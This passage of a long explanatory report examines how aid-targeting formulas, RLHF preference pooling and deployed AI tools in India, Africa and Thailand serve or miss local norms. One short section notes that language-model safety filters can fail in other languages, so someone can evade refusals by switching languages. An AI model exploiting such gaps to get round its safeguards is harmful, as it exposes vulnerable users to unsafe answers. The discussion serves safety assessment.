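|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 59% | about 6% |
| High-stakes experiment | 68% | about 10% |
| National programme | 38% | about 13% |

Villages favoured poorer households in all three. The national figure is lower partly because households already on other government programmes were not eligible, and these included many of the poorest. When Sumarto and colleagues counted all government aid in rural areas together, the odds fell by 56%. Even at equal consumption, villages were more likely in every case to choose widows and households that spent a larger share of their budget on food. In the two later programmes, they also favoured households that had experienced illness.

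Neither programme repeated the original method exactly. In the high-stakes experiment, residents could add or remove names, but they started from a list of the poorest households according to the formula, which filled about three-quarters of the places. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of what villagers would do alone. These residents were more satisfied with the process than those in the formula villages, but they wanted to change just as many names on the final list. In the national programme, small committees consulted neighbourhood heads and took a list to a public meeting, without outside facilitators. Sumarto and colleagues had no data on satisfaction or neighbours' rankings for this programme, so they could show that it favoured the poor but could not check whether villagers agreed with the choices.

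Several economists worked on all these studies, so results from elsewhere are useful. In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues also found that a proxy means test identified households with low consumption better than community meetings did, and that the meetings were more likely to select widows and widowers.

### Scores from phone records

To the researchers' knowledge, the Bangladesh study is the first to compare a proxy means test, community targeting and phone-based scores directly. The charity GiveDirectly used the three approaches to deliver about $300 each to 22,000 households. To judge accuracy, the researchers surveyed the consumption of 5,006 households, held ranking meetings in 180 neighbourhoods and obtained phone records, with consent, from all four mobile operators in the area. The proxy means test was clearly the most accurate, followed by the phone-based score and then the community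 meetings.

This ranking again depends on measuring poverty by consumption, which the phone model was trained to predict but the community meetings were not trying to estimate. The proxy means test may also look better than it would in practice, because the researchers fitted it to fresh, detailed data with modern methods.

The main argument for phone records is that they cost less. A proxy means test requires the government to send someone to every household, including the many that will receive nothing, whereas scoring millions of phone users adds little expense. If the budget is small relative to the number of households, the money saved on surveys can do more good than the lost accuracy does harm. Aiken and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from Togo, where GiveDirectly and the government had run a cash programme, Novissi, in 2021. Using budgets from many countries, they estimate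 that phone-based targeting would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. They value aid by its effect on consumption, so a village that also cares about widowhood could reasonably reach a different answer.

Developers can give these models another target. *Dissecting racial bias*, the study of health costs in the previous section, shows how much can change when only the target changes. The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) describes a study in Afghanistan that trained a model to identify households eligible for an existing anti-poverty programme. Phone records alone did about as well as standard survey measures of poverty. Combined with survey data, they reached an AUC of 0.78, meaning the model would rank a random eligible household above a random ineligible one 78% of the time. In principle, a developer could use village rankings as the target. Someone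 would first have to collect the rankings, and the model would work in a new village only if its residents judged poverty in a similar way.

More recent work on poverty maps, which use phone or satellite data to estimate the wealth of whole areas, has a similar limit. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) tests whether a map finds the same areas as a reference ranking when the budget is limited. The paper notes that this does not measure welfare gains or whether the right households are eligible. The test also takes the reference ranking as given.

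Human Rights Watch (2023) found that Jordan's Takaful programme leaves many people without support because their hardship does not match its algorithm's model of poverty. The government launched the programme in 2019 with World Bank support, and it pays families roughly $56 to $192 a month, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. After an initial screening, the algorithm ranks households on 57 indicators, including their size and whether they own cars, livestock or businesses. AP (2023) reported that owners of modest businesses are among those who go without support.

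Human Rights Watch relied on interviews and World Bank documents, which can show how the formula excludes people but not how often. It recommends that Jordan and the World Bank stop targeting cash purely on income and socio-economic status and move towards universal social protection, which goes further than improving the formula. That would remove the need to agree on who is poorest, but for a given budget, payments would be smaller.

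### Inferring a policy's weights from its choices

A programme that puts one group first may value that group more, or may simply expect the aid to help it more. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed a method to separate the two. They assume that a programme ranks households by

welfare gain = weight on the household × benefit to the household

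If an analyst can estimate the benefits, the ranking reveals something about the weights. Suppose a programme ranks three households as follows (the figures are invented):

| Rank | Household | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indigenous | 20 |
| 2 | Non-indigenous | 12 |
| 3 | Indigenous | 15 |

The programme ranked three households. The first was indigenous and would gain 20 from the aid, the second was non-indigenous and would gain 12, and the third was indigenous and would gain 15. Let the weight on a non-indigenous household be 1 and the weight on an indigenous household be w. The first household ranks above the second, so 20w > 12 and w is more than 0.6. The second ranks above the third, so 12 > 15w and w is less than 0.8. Although the programme ranked an indigenous household first, it gave indigenous households less weight, since it placed the third household below one that would gain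 less.

With thousands of households, the comparisons contradict one another, so the researchers allow for some error and look for the weights that make the observed ranking most likely. They estimate the benefits from a randomised trial, using a machine-learning method that predicts how the effect of aid differs between households. When a programme affects several outcomes, such as consumption, health and schooling, they also estimate the value the ranking implies for each one.

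They applied this to PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme that used a proxy means test. Indigenous households were more likely to receive its aid, but they also benefited so much more from it that the ranking was consistent with giving them a weight 11.7% lower than other households. The implied weight rose by 5.7% for each extra household member and was 32.8% lower if the household head had a high-school education. These weights were similar to the preferences Mexican residents expressed in a 2021 survey. The best ranking also depended heavily on which outcome the policymaker valued. One who cared only about schooling should have given priority to richer households, and one who cared only about health should have favoured indigenous households.

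The result does not show what PROGRESA's designers intended. The method assumes that any outcome the analyst omits has no value. If the designers relied on a characteristic missing from the analysis, their preference would appear as a weight on something correlated with it. The method also requires a trial that gave aid to some households of every type, including types the programme would normally exclude, and few villages will have one.

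Even so, the method lets researchers compare the values implied by a formula with those residents say they hold. It also shows a gap in the Indonesian evidence, because Alatas and colleagues compared widows with other people at the same level of consumption but did not estimate how much the money helped each of them. The meetings may have favoured widows because residents cared more about their welfare, or because they thought widows would gain more from the payment.

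### A tool that leaves the choice to the village

Commons Connect, a planning tool for villages in rural India, provides data without ranking anyone. A non-profit based at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi developed it, and villages use it to propose wells, farm ponds and other works. Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino (2026) studied its pilots in *Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools*. At the time of the study, villages funded these works mainly through India's rural employment guarantee.

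The tool's developers use machine learning to detect water bodies, crops and changes in the landscape from satellite and environmental data. Local facilitators, called landscape stewards, then visit each settlement and add details the data doesn't include, such as whether a well needs repair and which castes can use it. Residents discuss the combined information and agree on a list of proposals. The tool turns the list into a report, which goes to the village council and then to the panchayat, the local governing body, for approval.

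The added information can change how the data are interpreted. A satellite image may show that a settlement has twelve wells. In one steward's example, households from the most disadvantaged castes and tribes have two of them and a less disadvantaged group has ten, which is a reason to build the next well for the first group. Visiting each settlement also includes people who rarely attend council meetings, some of whom live more than two kilometres away. Project staff said that capture of planning by local elites was one of the reasons they built the tool, so the reassuring result from Indonesia may not apply in these villages.

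When the tool's output conflicts with the residents' account, the residents' account takes precedence. One steward estimated that the data were wrong 10–20% of the time and said of the villagers, "They know their village much better." Staff at one partner organisation taught their teams to test a similar tool's output rather than believe it, and another staff member said that a technical reason was not enough to reject a request. In the Indonesian hybrid, by contrast, the formula's result took precedence over the meeting's.

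Ganapathy and colleagues spoke to 25 community members, 18 stewards and 15 staff. The partner organisations arranged the visits, and most of the evidence about residents' views came through staff and stewards, who tend to be better educated than the people they speak for. The final reports were available only in English, and stewards still needed help from staff to interpret some of the data. The researchers had no evidence on whether disadvantaged groups got more wells. Their interviews support the claim that the tool made unequal access easier to see and discuss, but the councils and panchayats still decide what to build.

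## How pooled training data averages away local norms

Anyone who disliked Indonesia's aid formula could in principle object to one of its 49 indicators. A language model's objective is harder to challenge because nobody writes it down. Developers estimate it from the choices of many judges, usually by merging those choices into one score. These pooled preferences combine judgements from many groups into a single training signal, with no record of which group gave which. A norm that few of the judges share can disappear from that signal without anyone deciding to reject it.

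### Training on comparisons

A language model first learns to predict text, much of it English text from the web. Developers then train it on human judgements, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. Developers repeat this with many prompts and many judges.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They adjust it until the scores predict the judges' choices as well as possible.
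3. Developers tune the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a judge prefers a to b) = e^r(a) ÷ (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap r(a) − r(b), and it is an even split when the two scores are equal. If judges pick a with frequency p, the best-fitting gap is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

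When developers fit the reward model, they lose information about group identity. A judge's choice depends partly on who the judge is, but the model receives only the prompt and the answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for information that affects the judgements but is not an input to the model that learns from them. The standard that a judge had in mind is also hidden context. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge may prefer an answer because it is fluent or accurate, so even comparisons from a single community are an unclear record of its values.

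### A worked example

Suppose 90% of the judges come from group A, where 80% prefer direct advice to gentle advice. The other 10% come from group B, where only 20% do. In the pooled data, 74% of judges prefer direct advice (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

| Judges | Share preferring direct advice | Fitted reward gap (direct minus gentle) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A alone | 80% | +1.39 |
| Group B alone | 20% | −1.39 |
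| Pooled, 90% A and 10% B | 74% | +1.05 |
| Pooled, half A and half B | 50% | 0 |

The reward model learns a gap of +1.05 and applies it to everyone, although B's own gap is −1.39. Collecting more data in the same proportions makes the pooled estimate more precise but no more accurate for B. The margin of error is about ±0.14 with 1,000 comparisons and about ±0.005 with a million.

Recruiting more judges from B would lower the reward gap, but the gap would turn negative only once B supplied more than half of the comparisons, and it would then be wrong for A. If each group supplied half, the gap would be zero, and the reward model would score both responses equally even though both groups have clear preferences. A developer could recover B's gap of −1.39 by fitting a separate reward model to B's comparisons.

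Tuning can make the loss larger. Suppose the original model gives direct advice half the time. With the usual penalty, the odds that the best tuned model gives direct advice are e^(gap ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the model gives direct advice 74% of the time, the same rate at which the judges preferred it. If β is 0.25, it does so 98.5% of the time. "Averaging" understates this second result, because nearly everyone gets the majority's style, including the one in five members of A who wanted something gentler.

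The example assumes that nothing in the prompt reveals the user's group. If members of B write in their own language or mention where they live, the reward model can learn a different gap for those prompts. But it will learn B's gap only if judges from B rated the answers. If judges from A rated them, it will learn what those judges think is suitable for B.

### What pooling computes

With two possible answers, pooling amounts to majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often people prefer an answer to each alternative, averaged over all the alternatives (Theorem 3.1). The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers.

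Borda count can overrule a majority, as in this invented case with three answers, where 60% of judges belong to A and 40% to B:

| Answer | A's ranking | B's ranking | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1st | 3rd | 0.6 |
| Gentle | 2nd | 1st | 0.7 |
| Vague | 3rd | 2nd | 0.2 |

Most judges prefer the direct answer to each of the others, yet the gentle answer gets the highest reward because every judge prefers it to the vague one. Without the vague answer, the direct one would win, so the result depends on which answers the developers include. Judges can also exploit the rule. If everyone in A falsely ranked the vague answer above the gentle one, the gentle answer's count would fall to 0.4 and the direct answer would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats such failures as inherited from voting theory. It adds that the analogy with elections is imperfect,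 because a language model has a vast range of possible answers and changes while developers are collecting the data.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off. Most applicants would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the well-off students a little reading, but poorer students may miss out on money they need for college.

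A hypothetical example shows why no amount of data would correct this. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 point each when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 20 points each. Mentioning it then produces an average gain of 3.2 points per student. If the poorer students gained only 2 points each, there would be an average loss of 0.4 points. The right policy differs between the two cases, but the comparisons are identical, with 80% of students against mentioning the grant and 20% in favour. More generally, no method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data (Theorem 3.4).

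Pooling is not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling ranks answers by average benefit if the judges' differences amount to random noise of the same kind for every answer. They also warn that a system that gave full weight to strong feelings could serve whoever had the most extreme ones.

The researchers found the effect of pooling in real training data, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some judges had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, the helpfulness model in 52.4% and the pooled model in 25.1%. The researchers also developed a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer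 instead of a single one. In one version, differences between the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for the separate halves, but only 53% for the pooled data. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that judges disagree, though it would not show who disagrees or why.

### Relationship advice on Reddit

The preference for direct advice in the worked example has a real counterpart in r/relationship_advice, a Reddit community where members vote on one another's answers. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) gave four low-cost language models the text of 11,565 posts and compared their advice with the top-voted substantial comment on each. He measured style with word lists, one of which yields a "leave ratio" that is higher when the advice leans towards leaving a partner and lower when it leans towards staying. As a check, two people compared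 50 pairs of answers, and whenever both saw a clear difference in this leaning, they agreed on which answer favoured leaving more.

| Leave ratio | Top comment | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | DeepSeek v3.2 | Ministral 8B | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11,565 posts | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 153 posts where at least 70% of comments favoured leaving | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

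The models seemed to register the relevant facts. When van Nuenen asked them to sort the posts by topic, all four classified the problem as harmful in 891 posts. But their average leave ratio on those posts was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the community. One woman wrote that her partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top comment called this abuse and told her to leave, while a model asked whether she had tried an open conversation about her feelings.

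The gap between the models and the community is widest in absolute terms where the community is most certain, as Van Nuenen emphasises. But he selected those posts because their comments favoured leaving, which by construction raises the human figure. The relative gap hardly changes, since the models average 51% of the community's ratio on all posts and 53% on the high-consensus ones. The models therefore do respond to the more serious cases, but from a lower starting point.

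The community is also an unusual standard for comparison. Its members upvote blunt, confident answers and assume that a person can afford to leave. Van Nuenen treats its advice as a local norm and doesn't claim it is correct. His study also can't show that pooling caused the difference. He lists the averaging of many sources in the training data as one possible cause, along with safety training and the general design of assistants. Someone who wants caution from a chatbot may prefer the models' answers, but members of this community would get advice in a style they regularly vote down.

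### Distance from the United States

Researchers have better data on whole countries from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and trust. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked one of OpenAI's GPT models each survey question 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, using 262 variables. They calculated how closely the model's average answers tracked each nation's own, then compared that similarity with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 of the nations.

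The model's agreement with local answers fell steeply as cultural distance from the United States grew (a correlation of −0.70). Its answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay and furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The result held in a rank-based test and after adjusting for similarities between neighbouring countries. But agreement was even more strongly correlated with income per person and with the UN's Human Development Index (0.85 for each), so distance from the United States may partly stand in for wealth. Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is the training text, which would mean that the skew was present before any judge compared the model's answers.

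Later work supports the earlier finding of a Western lean but gives reason to distrust precise measurements of it. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers ten survey questions to place them on a standard map of national values. One axis of the map runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and participation. Two models refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten all landed in the self-expression half, which is consistent with a Western lean. But changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries.

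Nguyen and Ahmad also compared the noise in each model's answers with the spread between models. The noise was larger in 42% of the valid cases, so it is unsafe to say that one model is more Western than another. This weakens the claim that they all lean the same way less, since similar models will have a small spread. The study measured the models' positions, not how agreement falls with distance, so it does not update the −0.70 figure, which comes from a model now several years old.

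A model does not necessarily reflect the values of the country where it was developed. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that Chinese models also give answers closer to those of American participants than to those of Chinese participants.

An anthropologist at the University of Puget Sound, writing in The Jakarta Post, describes what this can look like. He questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian. Their answers about *pendidikan* (education) focused on personal development, critical thinking and the job market, and largely left out the ethical discipline that Indonesian traditions emphasise. When asked to define *malu*, usually translated as "shame", their definitions included its social side, a sense of one's place among other people. But when a question used the word in a scenario, all three treated it as a private emotion to manage. The study was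 small, the article does not say how many prompts he used, and he judged the answers himself. If the *malu* result holds up, a model can give a word's local meaning when asked for a definition and still fail to apply it, a problem that a test of knowledge would miss.

### When suggestions change the writer

A writing tool suggests words while a person is still deciding what to say. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each participant wrote short pieces in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, inline suggestions from GPT-4o that they could accept with one key.

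To compare the texts, the researchers turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To find out who moved towards whom, the researchers also compared writers with suggestions in one country to writers without them in the other. Both effects were small, but suggestions moved Indians' writing towards that of unaided Americans (an effect of 0.22 standard deviations) more than they moved Americans' writing towards that of unaided Indians (0.12).

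A second test supported the same conclusion. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell whether an Indian or an American had written a text. Its accuracy was 90.6% for unaided texts and 83.5% for those written with suggestions. For the emails alone, which mention no festivals or dishes, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The suggestions apparently changed the writing's style as well as its subjects. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain this, since errors fell by a similar amount in both countries.

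The suggestions also changed what people wrote. The first food the tool suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions wrote more about family gatherings and happiness. Both nationalities wrote faster with the tool, but each accepted suggestion sped Indians up less, and they more often had to edit it.

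The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its exact size. Only 24 Indians wrote without suggestions. The main similarity test also overstates its certainty, because it treats thousands of pairs of texts as independent when the same 118 people wrote them all. Participants came from an online work platform, whose Indian users may know American culture better than most Indians do. That would tend to make the measured effect smaller.

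### Steering a model with a prompt

Defenders of general-purpose models can reply that this criticism applies only to default answers, since current models hold a great deal of information about other societies and a user or developer can simply tell them which one to consider. Recent evidence largely supports this reply for national averages. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, put ten survey questions about 40 countries to four recent models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash), again using a two-axis map of values. On their scale, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey result. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24.

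The remaining errors have no simple relationship to distance from the United States. The models placed Iran most accurately, with an average error of 0.09, and four of the five societies they placed least accurately were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The models' descriptions were also out of date, best matching surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest ones. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced a median of 45% to 68% of the change. Adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference. A community whose norms are changing could therefore get a description that fits its norms of several years ago better than its current ones.

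Simply writing prompts in the local language is less reliable. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) concludes that the language of a prompt can steer a model significantly towards a country's opinions, but Daryani and colleagues cite other studies in which using the local language did not consistently reduce the Western skew. The Indonesian observations are also evidence against relying on it.

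A country's average also hides differences between people and between situations. Yao and colleagues collected surveys and judgements from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Telling a model which culture to represent brought its answers closer to people's values, but the answers varied less than the people's did and reflected some subgroups more than others. People's scores on abstract value questionnaires also only weakly predicted what they prioritised in concrete situations. A model that scores well on Daryani and colleagues' test might therefore still give poor advice about a particular family dispute.

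Van Nuenen tried to steer the models towards a smaller community by asking them to reply to 500 posts as a commenter on r/relationship_advice would. This narrowed the gap between the models and the community by 48% for hedging and 38% for recommendations to leave, but it widened another gap by 77%. Members often tell people that they may act ("you can leave"), whereas the models offer sympathy, and did so even more when imitating the community. DeepSeek v3.2 produced blunt advice that could have come from a member, while GPT-4.1-nano continued to hedge. These were cheap models, and stronger ones may imitate better.

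Steering also requires someone who can write the prompt. People who type into an email program or a word processor usually cannot instruct the model behind it. When Agarwal and colleagues tested their tool, its suggestions became Indian only after the text contained something Indian, and by then the writer had already seen the Western ones. A developer can add a country's name to the prompt for every user there, but few communities are as well documented as a country. Adding "Andhra Pradesh" to a farmer's prompt, for example, would not show whether she has stopped using urea.

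## How a system fails when local conditions are missing from its design

A system can fail people even when it is designed to serve their aims. A veterinary chatbot designed to help a farmer treat a sick goat may not recognise the farmer's word for fever. The fullest account of such failures comes from Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, who studied eight AI systems that non-profits were running in seven countries and 18 languages.

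### Eight systems and the people who built them

The researchers chose systems for health, farming, education or law that had active users outside the West and were free for those users. In June and July 2025 they interviewed ten developers and seven domain experts. The experts were practitioners who worked with field staff and users and told the developers what was needed. The researchers also read papers and documentation about each project, and sent participants a summary to correct.

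| System | What it does | Where | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| VetBot | Answers farmers' questions about sick animals | India | under 500 users |
| FarmerChat | Advises farmers | Ethiopia, India, Kenya, Nigeria | about 15,000 farmers |
| PROMPTS | Answers mothers' questions by text message | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria | about 350,000 women |
| CataractBot | Answers patients' questions before and after eye surgery | India | about 2,000 patients |
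| ASHABot | Answers community health workers' questions | India | about 5,000 health workers |
| ReadAI (a pseudonym) | Assesses how well children read aloud | Colombia, India | about 5,000 children |
| Shiksha Copilot | Drafts lesson plans | India | about 1,100 teachers |
| LegalTranslateAI (a pseudonym) | Translates court judgments | Bangladesh, India | about 120,000 judgments |

The figure for FarmerChat is far below the 400,000 users reported on the Indian government's portal, perhaps because the lower figure is older or counts only some users.

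The researchers did not interview end users, so the study includes only failures that a developer or an expert noticed. It may miss, for example, a farmer who gave up after two useless answers. Two of the four researchers had helped build CataractBot, ASHABot and Shiksha Copilot, but a colleague with few ties to the participants conducted the interviews without them. Seven of the eight systems operate in India. All eight were still running, so the sample excludes projects that had shut down because of local conditions. For these reasons, the study probably understates how often such systems fail. The failures it describes are fairly credible, since developers have little reason to invent faults in their own work.

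Varuvel Dennison and colleagues group the local conditions that mattered into six factors: language, institution, safety, task, end-user demography (who the users are and where they live) and domain (the specialist knowledge of a field such as veterinary medicine).

### Language, domain and users

Farmers in Tamil Nadu used dialect words, including several for "fever", that VetBot did not recognise. Its developers added the words to the prompt, the instructions that go to the language model with each question. But new variants kept appearing until the developers could no longer keep up, and the project asked farmers to use "standard Tamil" instead. This was presumably hardest for those with the least schooling, who may also have had the fewest other places to ask. An expert on FarmerChat described the same problem with words understood only within a small area, and said that handling them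 was almost impossible for a large service, "at least for now".

A gap in domain knowledge can be harder to notice, because the system still gives a confident answer. When someone asked VetBot about lambs, it returned treatments for goats. The Tamil word for goat is *aadu* and the term for lamb is *semmari aadu*, so a search for lambs can easily match documents about goats. As with FarmerChat's confusion of mushrooms and lentils, the documents were sound but did not address the question. Developers often restrict a system to vetted documents to stop it from inventing facts, but it can still retrieve a correct fact about the wrong animal. VetBot's experts caught the error, but a farmer who trusted the answer might not have.

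Users' circumstances matter too. For a lesson on the nutrients in everyday meals, the language model behind Shiksha Copilot often suggested dishes such as Caesar salad. Children in rural India rarely encounter Caesar salad, so it can't help them connect the lesson to what they eat at home. A developer thought such examples might reduce learning, though the study did not measure this. The team could easily fix the problem by asking the model for Indian examples.

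FarmerChat had a harder problem with Kikuyu, a Kenyan language. Language models could write it, but no speech recogniser for it existed at the time of the interviews. Many farmers are much more comfortable speaking than typing, so Kikuyu speakers who struggled to type could not use the model's ability to write their language.

### When the usual design does not suit the task

ReadAI listens to a child reading aloud and notes the mistakes. The team first recorded children with noise-cancelling microphones to get clean training data. But assessors usually test children in noisy places, and the model trained on those recordings performed poorly there. The team had to collect new recordings under realistic conditions.

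Another difficulty, besides noise, was that an ordinary speech recogniser uses knowledge of the language to guess what the speaker meant. This helps with dictation but can hide mistakes in a reading test. If the page says "the horse ate the hay" and a child reads "the house ate the hay", a recogniser that relies on likely meaning may write "horse". A ReadAI developer explained that an assessment system should depend more on the sound itself. A recogniser that scores better on ordinary speech could therefore be worse for testing children's reading.

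### Institutional rules and staff time

Indian teachers submit their lesson plans to supervisors as official records, and each state prescribes a format. According to an expert on Shiksha Copilot, teachers would not consider a plan in the wrong format, however good its content. Telangana's format differs from Karnataka's, so a plan that is usable in one state may not be in the other. A test that measured only teaching quality would not have revealed this problem.

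Rules also change after a system is launched. Rajasthan introduced the LADO scheme, which gives money to families with a baby girl. Families often ask community health workers about such benefits, and the workers relied on ASHABot for answers. But nobody had added the new scheme to the bot's documents, so it failed to respond. Experts found the gap through user feedback and the bot's logs, then updated the documents. In the meantime, a family could have missed hearing about money it was entitled to. Still, failing to answer is safer than answering from training data, since a general model might have described an older scheme.

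When ASHABot's documents contained no answer, it forwarded the question to several local experts on WhatsApp and combined their replies. Health workers usually needed an answer immediately to respond to a patient, but the experts had their own work and often replied too late. By then the health workers had looked elsewhere or, in some cases, left the patient without guidance. CataractBot also passed unanswered questions to people, with better results. Its doctors were already supporting patients through WhatsApp groups, and patients expected busy doctors to take a while. Whether a fallback to human experts works therefore depends on how long users can wait and how much time the experts have.

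Trust also depends on institutions. When FarmerChat advertised on Facebook, many people assumed it was a scam because it was free. PROMPTS signed agreements with county governments before it launched and used the county's name, so mothers treated it as a government service. VetBot tried to expand through volunteers without government involvement, and Varuvel Dennison and colleagues attribute its limited reach to this approach. But VetBot had launched only that year, which may partly explain why it had few users.

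### Safety filters in other languages

Developers train general models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for instructions to make weapons. A healthcare developer told the researchers that these protections can break down in other languages. Someone with bad intentions can exploit this by switching languages, and an ordinary user can get an unsafe answer when the model does not recognise a sensitive subject. The developer considered suicide prevention a particular problem, because people speak about suicide in metaphors that differ between cultures. For example, if a woman expressed despair through a local idiom, a filter trained mostly on English might not flag it, and the chatbot would reply as if to an everyday message.

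This is one person's account from mid-2025, with no measurements, so it cannot show how often filters fail or how well the newest models perform. PROMPTS offers somewhat firmer evidence about a related tool, a classifier that decides whether a message goes to the language model or to a human help desk. PROMPTS users often mix a local language with English in one message, and ready-made classifiers consistently failed to identify what such messages were about. An error like this could keep an urgent question from reaching a person. The team labelled about 100,000 past messages and trained its own classifier.

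What counts as safe also varies with local law. Revealing a baby's sex during pregnancy is illegal in India, so ASHABot rejects questions about it. A filter designed for another country might let those questions through. Chatham House argues that a risk assessment for a model in Britain or the United States should not simply carry over to Bangladesh or Kenya.

The eight projects worked systematically on accuracy and on preventing obviously risky behaviour, but they gave no attention to cultural, caste or identity bias. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues attribute this to a lack of time and resources. As a result, nobody knows how much bias the systems contain. A set of lesson plans could match the curriculum, follow the right format and contain no language errors, yet always give doctors high-caste surnames and cleaners low-caste ones. The study included no user interviews, which might have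 revealed such problems.

More money might not be enough to fix this. *Responsible AI to Enable Flourishing in and by Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2025), a white paper from the British research network RAi UK, notes that technology projects usually reach communities through local partner organisations. These partners have to work within centuries-old hierarchies that it may not be in their interest to challenge. The white paper is discussing access to new technology, but the same organisations would often be the ones to notice and report caste bias in an AI system.

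### Google's eye-screening trial in Thailand

An earlier and better-known case involves diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and a result could take up to ten weeks. Google had developed a model that detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

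In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics to see how the system worked in practice. They found that the model required better images than the clinics could reliably provide. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones to keep its results accurate. Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

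Under the trial's original rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The journey could be long, because most Thai patients with diabetes live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. A patient with healthy eyes could therefore lose a day's work because the image was taken in a badly lit room. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images in which they saw no sign of disease, and some spent time retaking or editing them. The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had poor internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

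The system's accuracy held up well in the clinic, although people often say that it failed there after succeeding in the laboratory. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020, probably as part of the same effort. For sight-threatening disease, its accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 93.5% for the specialists who checked every image, and it detected more of the cases (91.4% against 84.8%). Even so, 31.5% of patients were referred because of disease, poor eyesight or images the system could not grade. The harm that Beede and colleagues describe came largely from these ungradable images and from what the trial's rules required next.

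### What later deployments changed

The team first changed those rules. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the team stopped referring every patient with an ungradable image. Instead, eye specialists reviewed the image alongside the patient's medical records to check that a referral was necessary. This spared some patients the journey without requiring a better model, though it used some of the specialist time that the system was meant to save.

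Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* later advised developers to train on images of realistic quality, test systems in working clinics and keep monitoring them after launch. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of monitoring, a check of about 1% of the photographs that the system had screened at 45 sites in southern India between 2019 and 2023. Among 3,941 patients with gradable photographs, the system detected 97.0% of the severe cases. That figure excludes another 596 patients, 13% of the sample, who had no gradable photograph.

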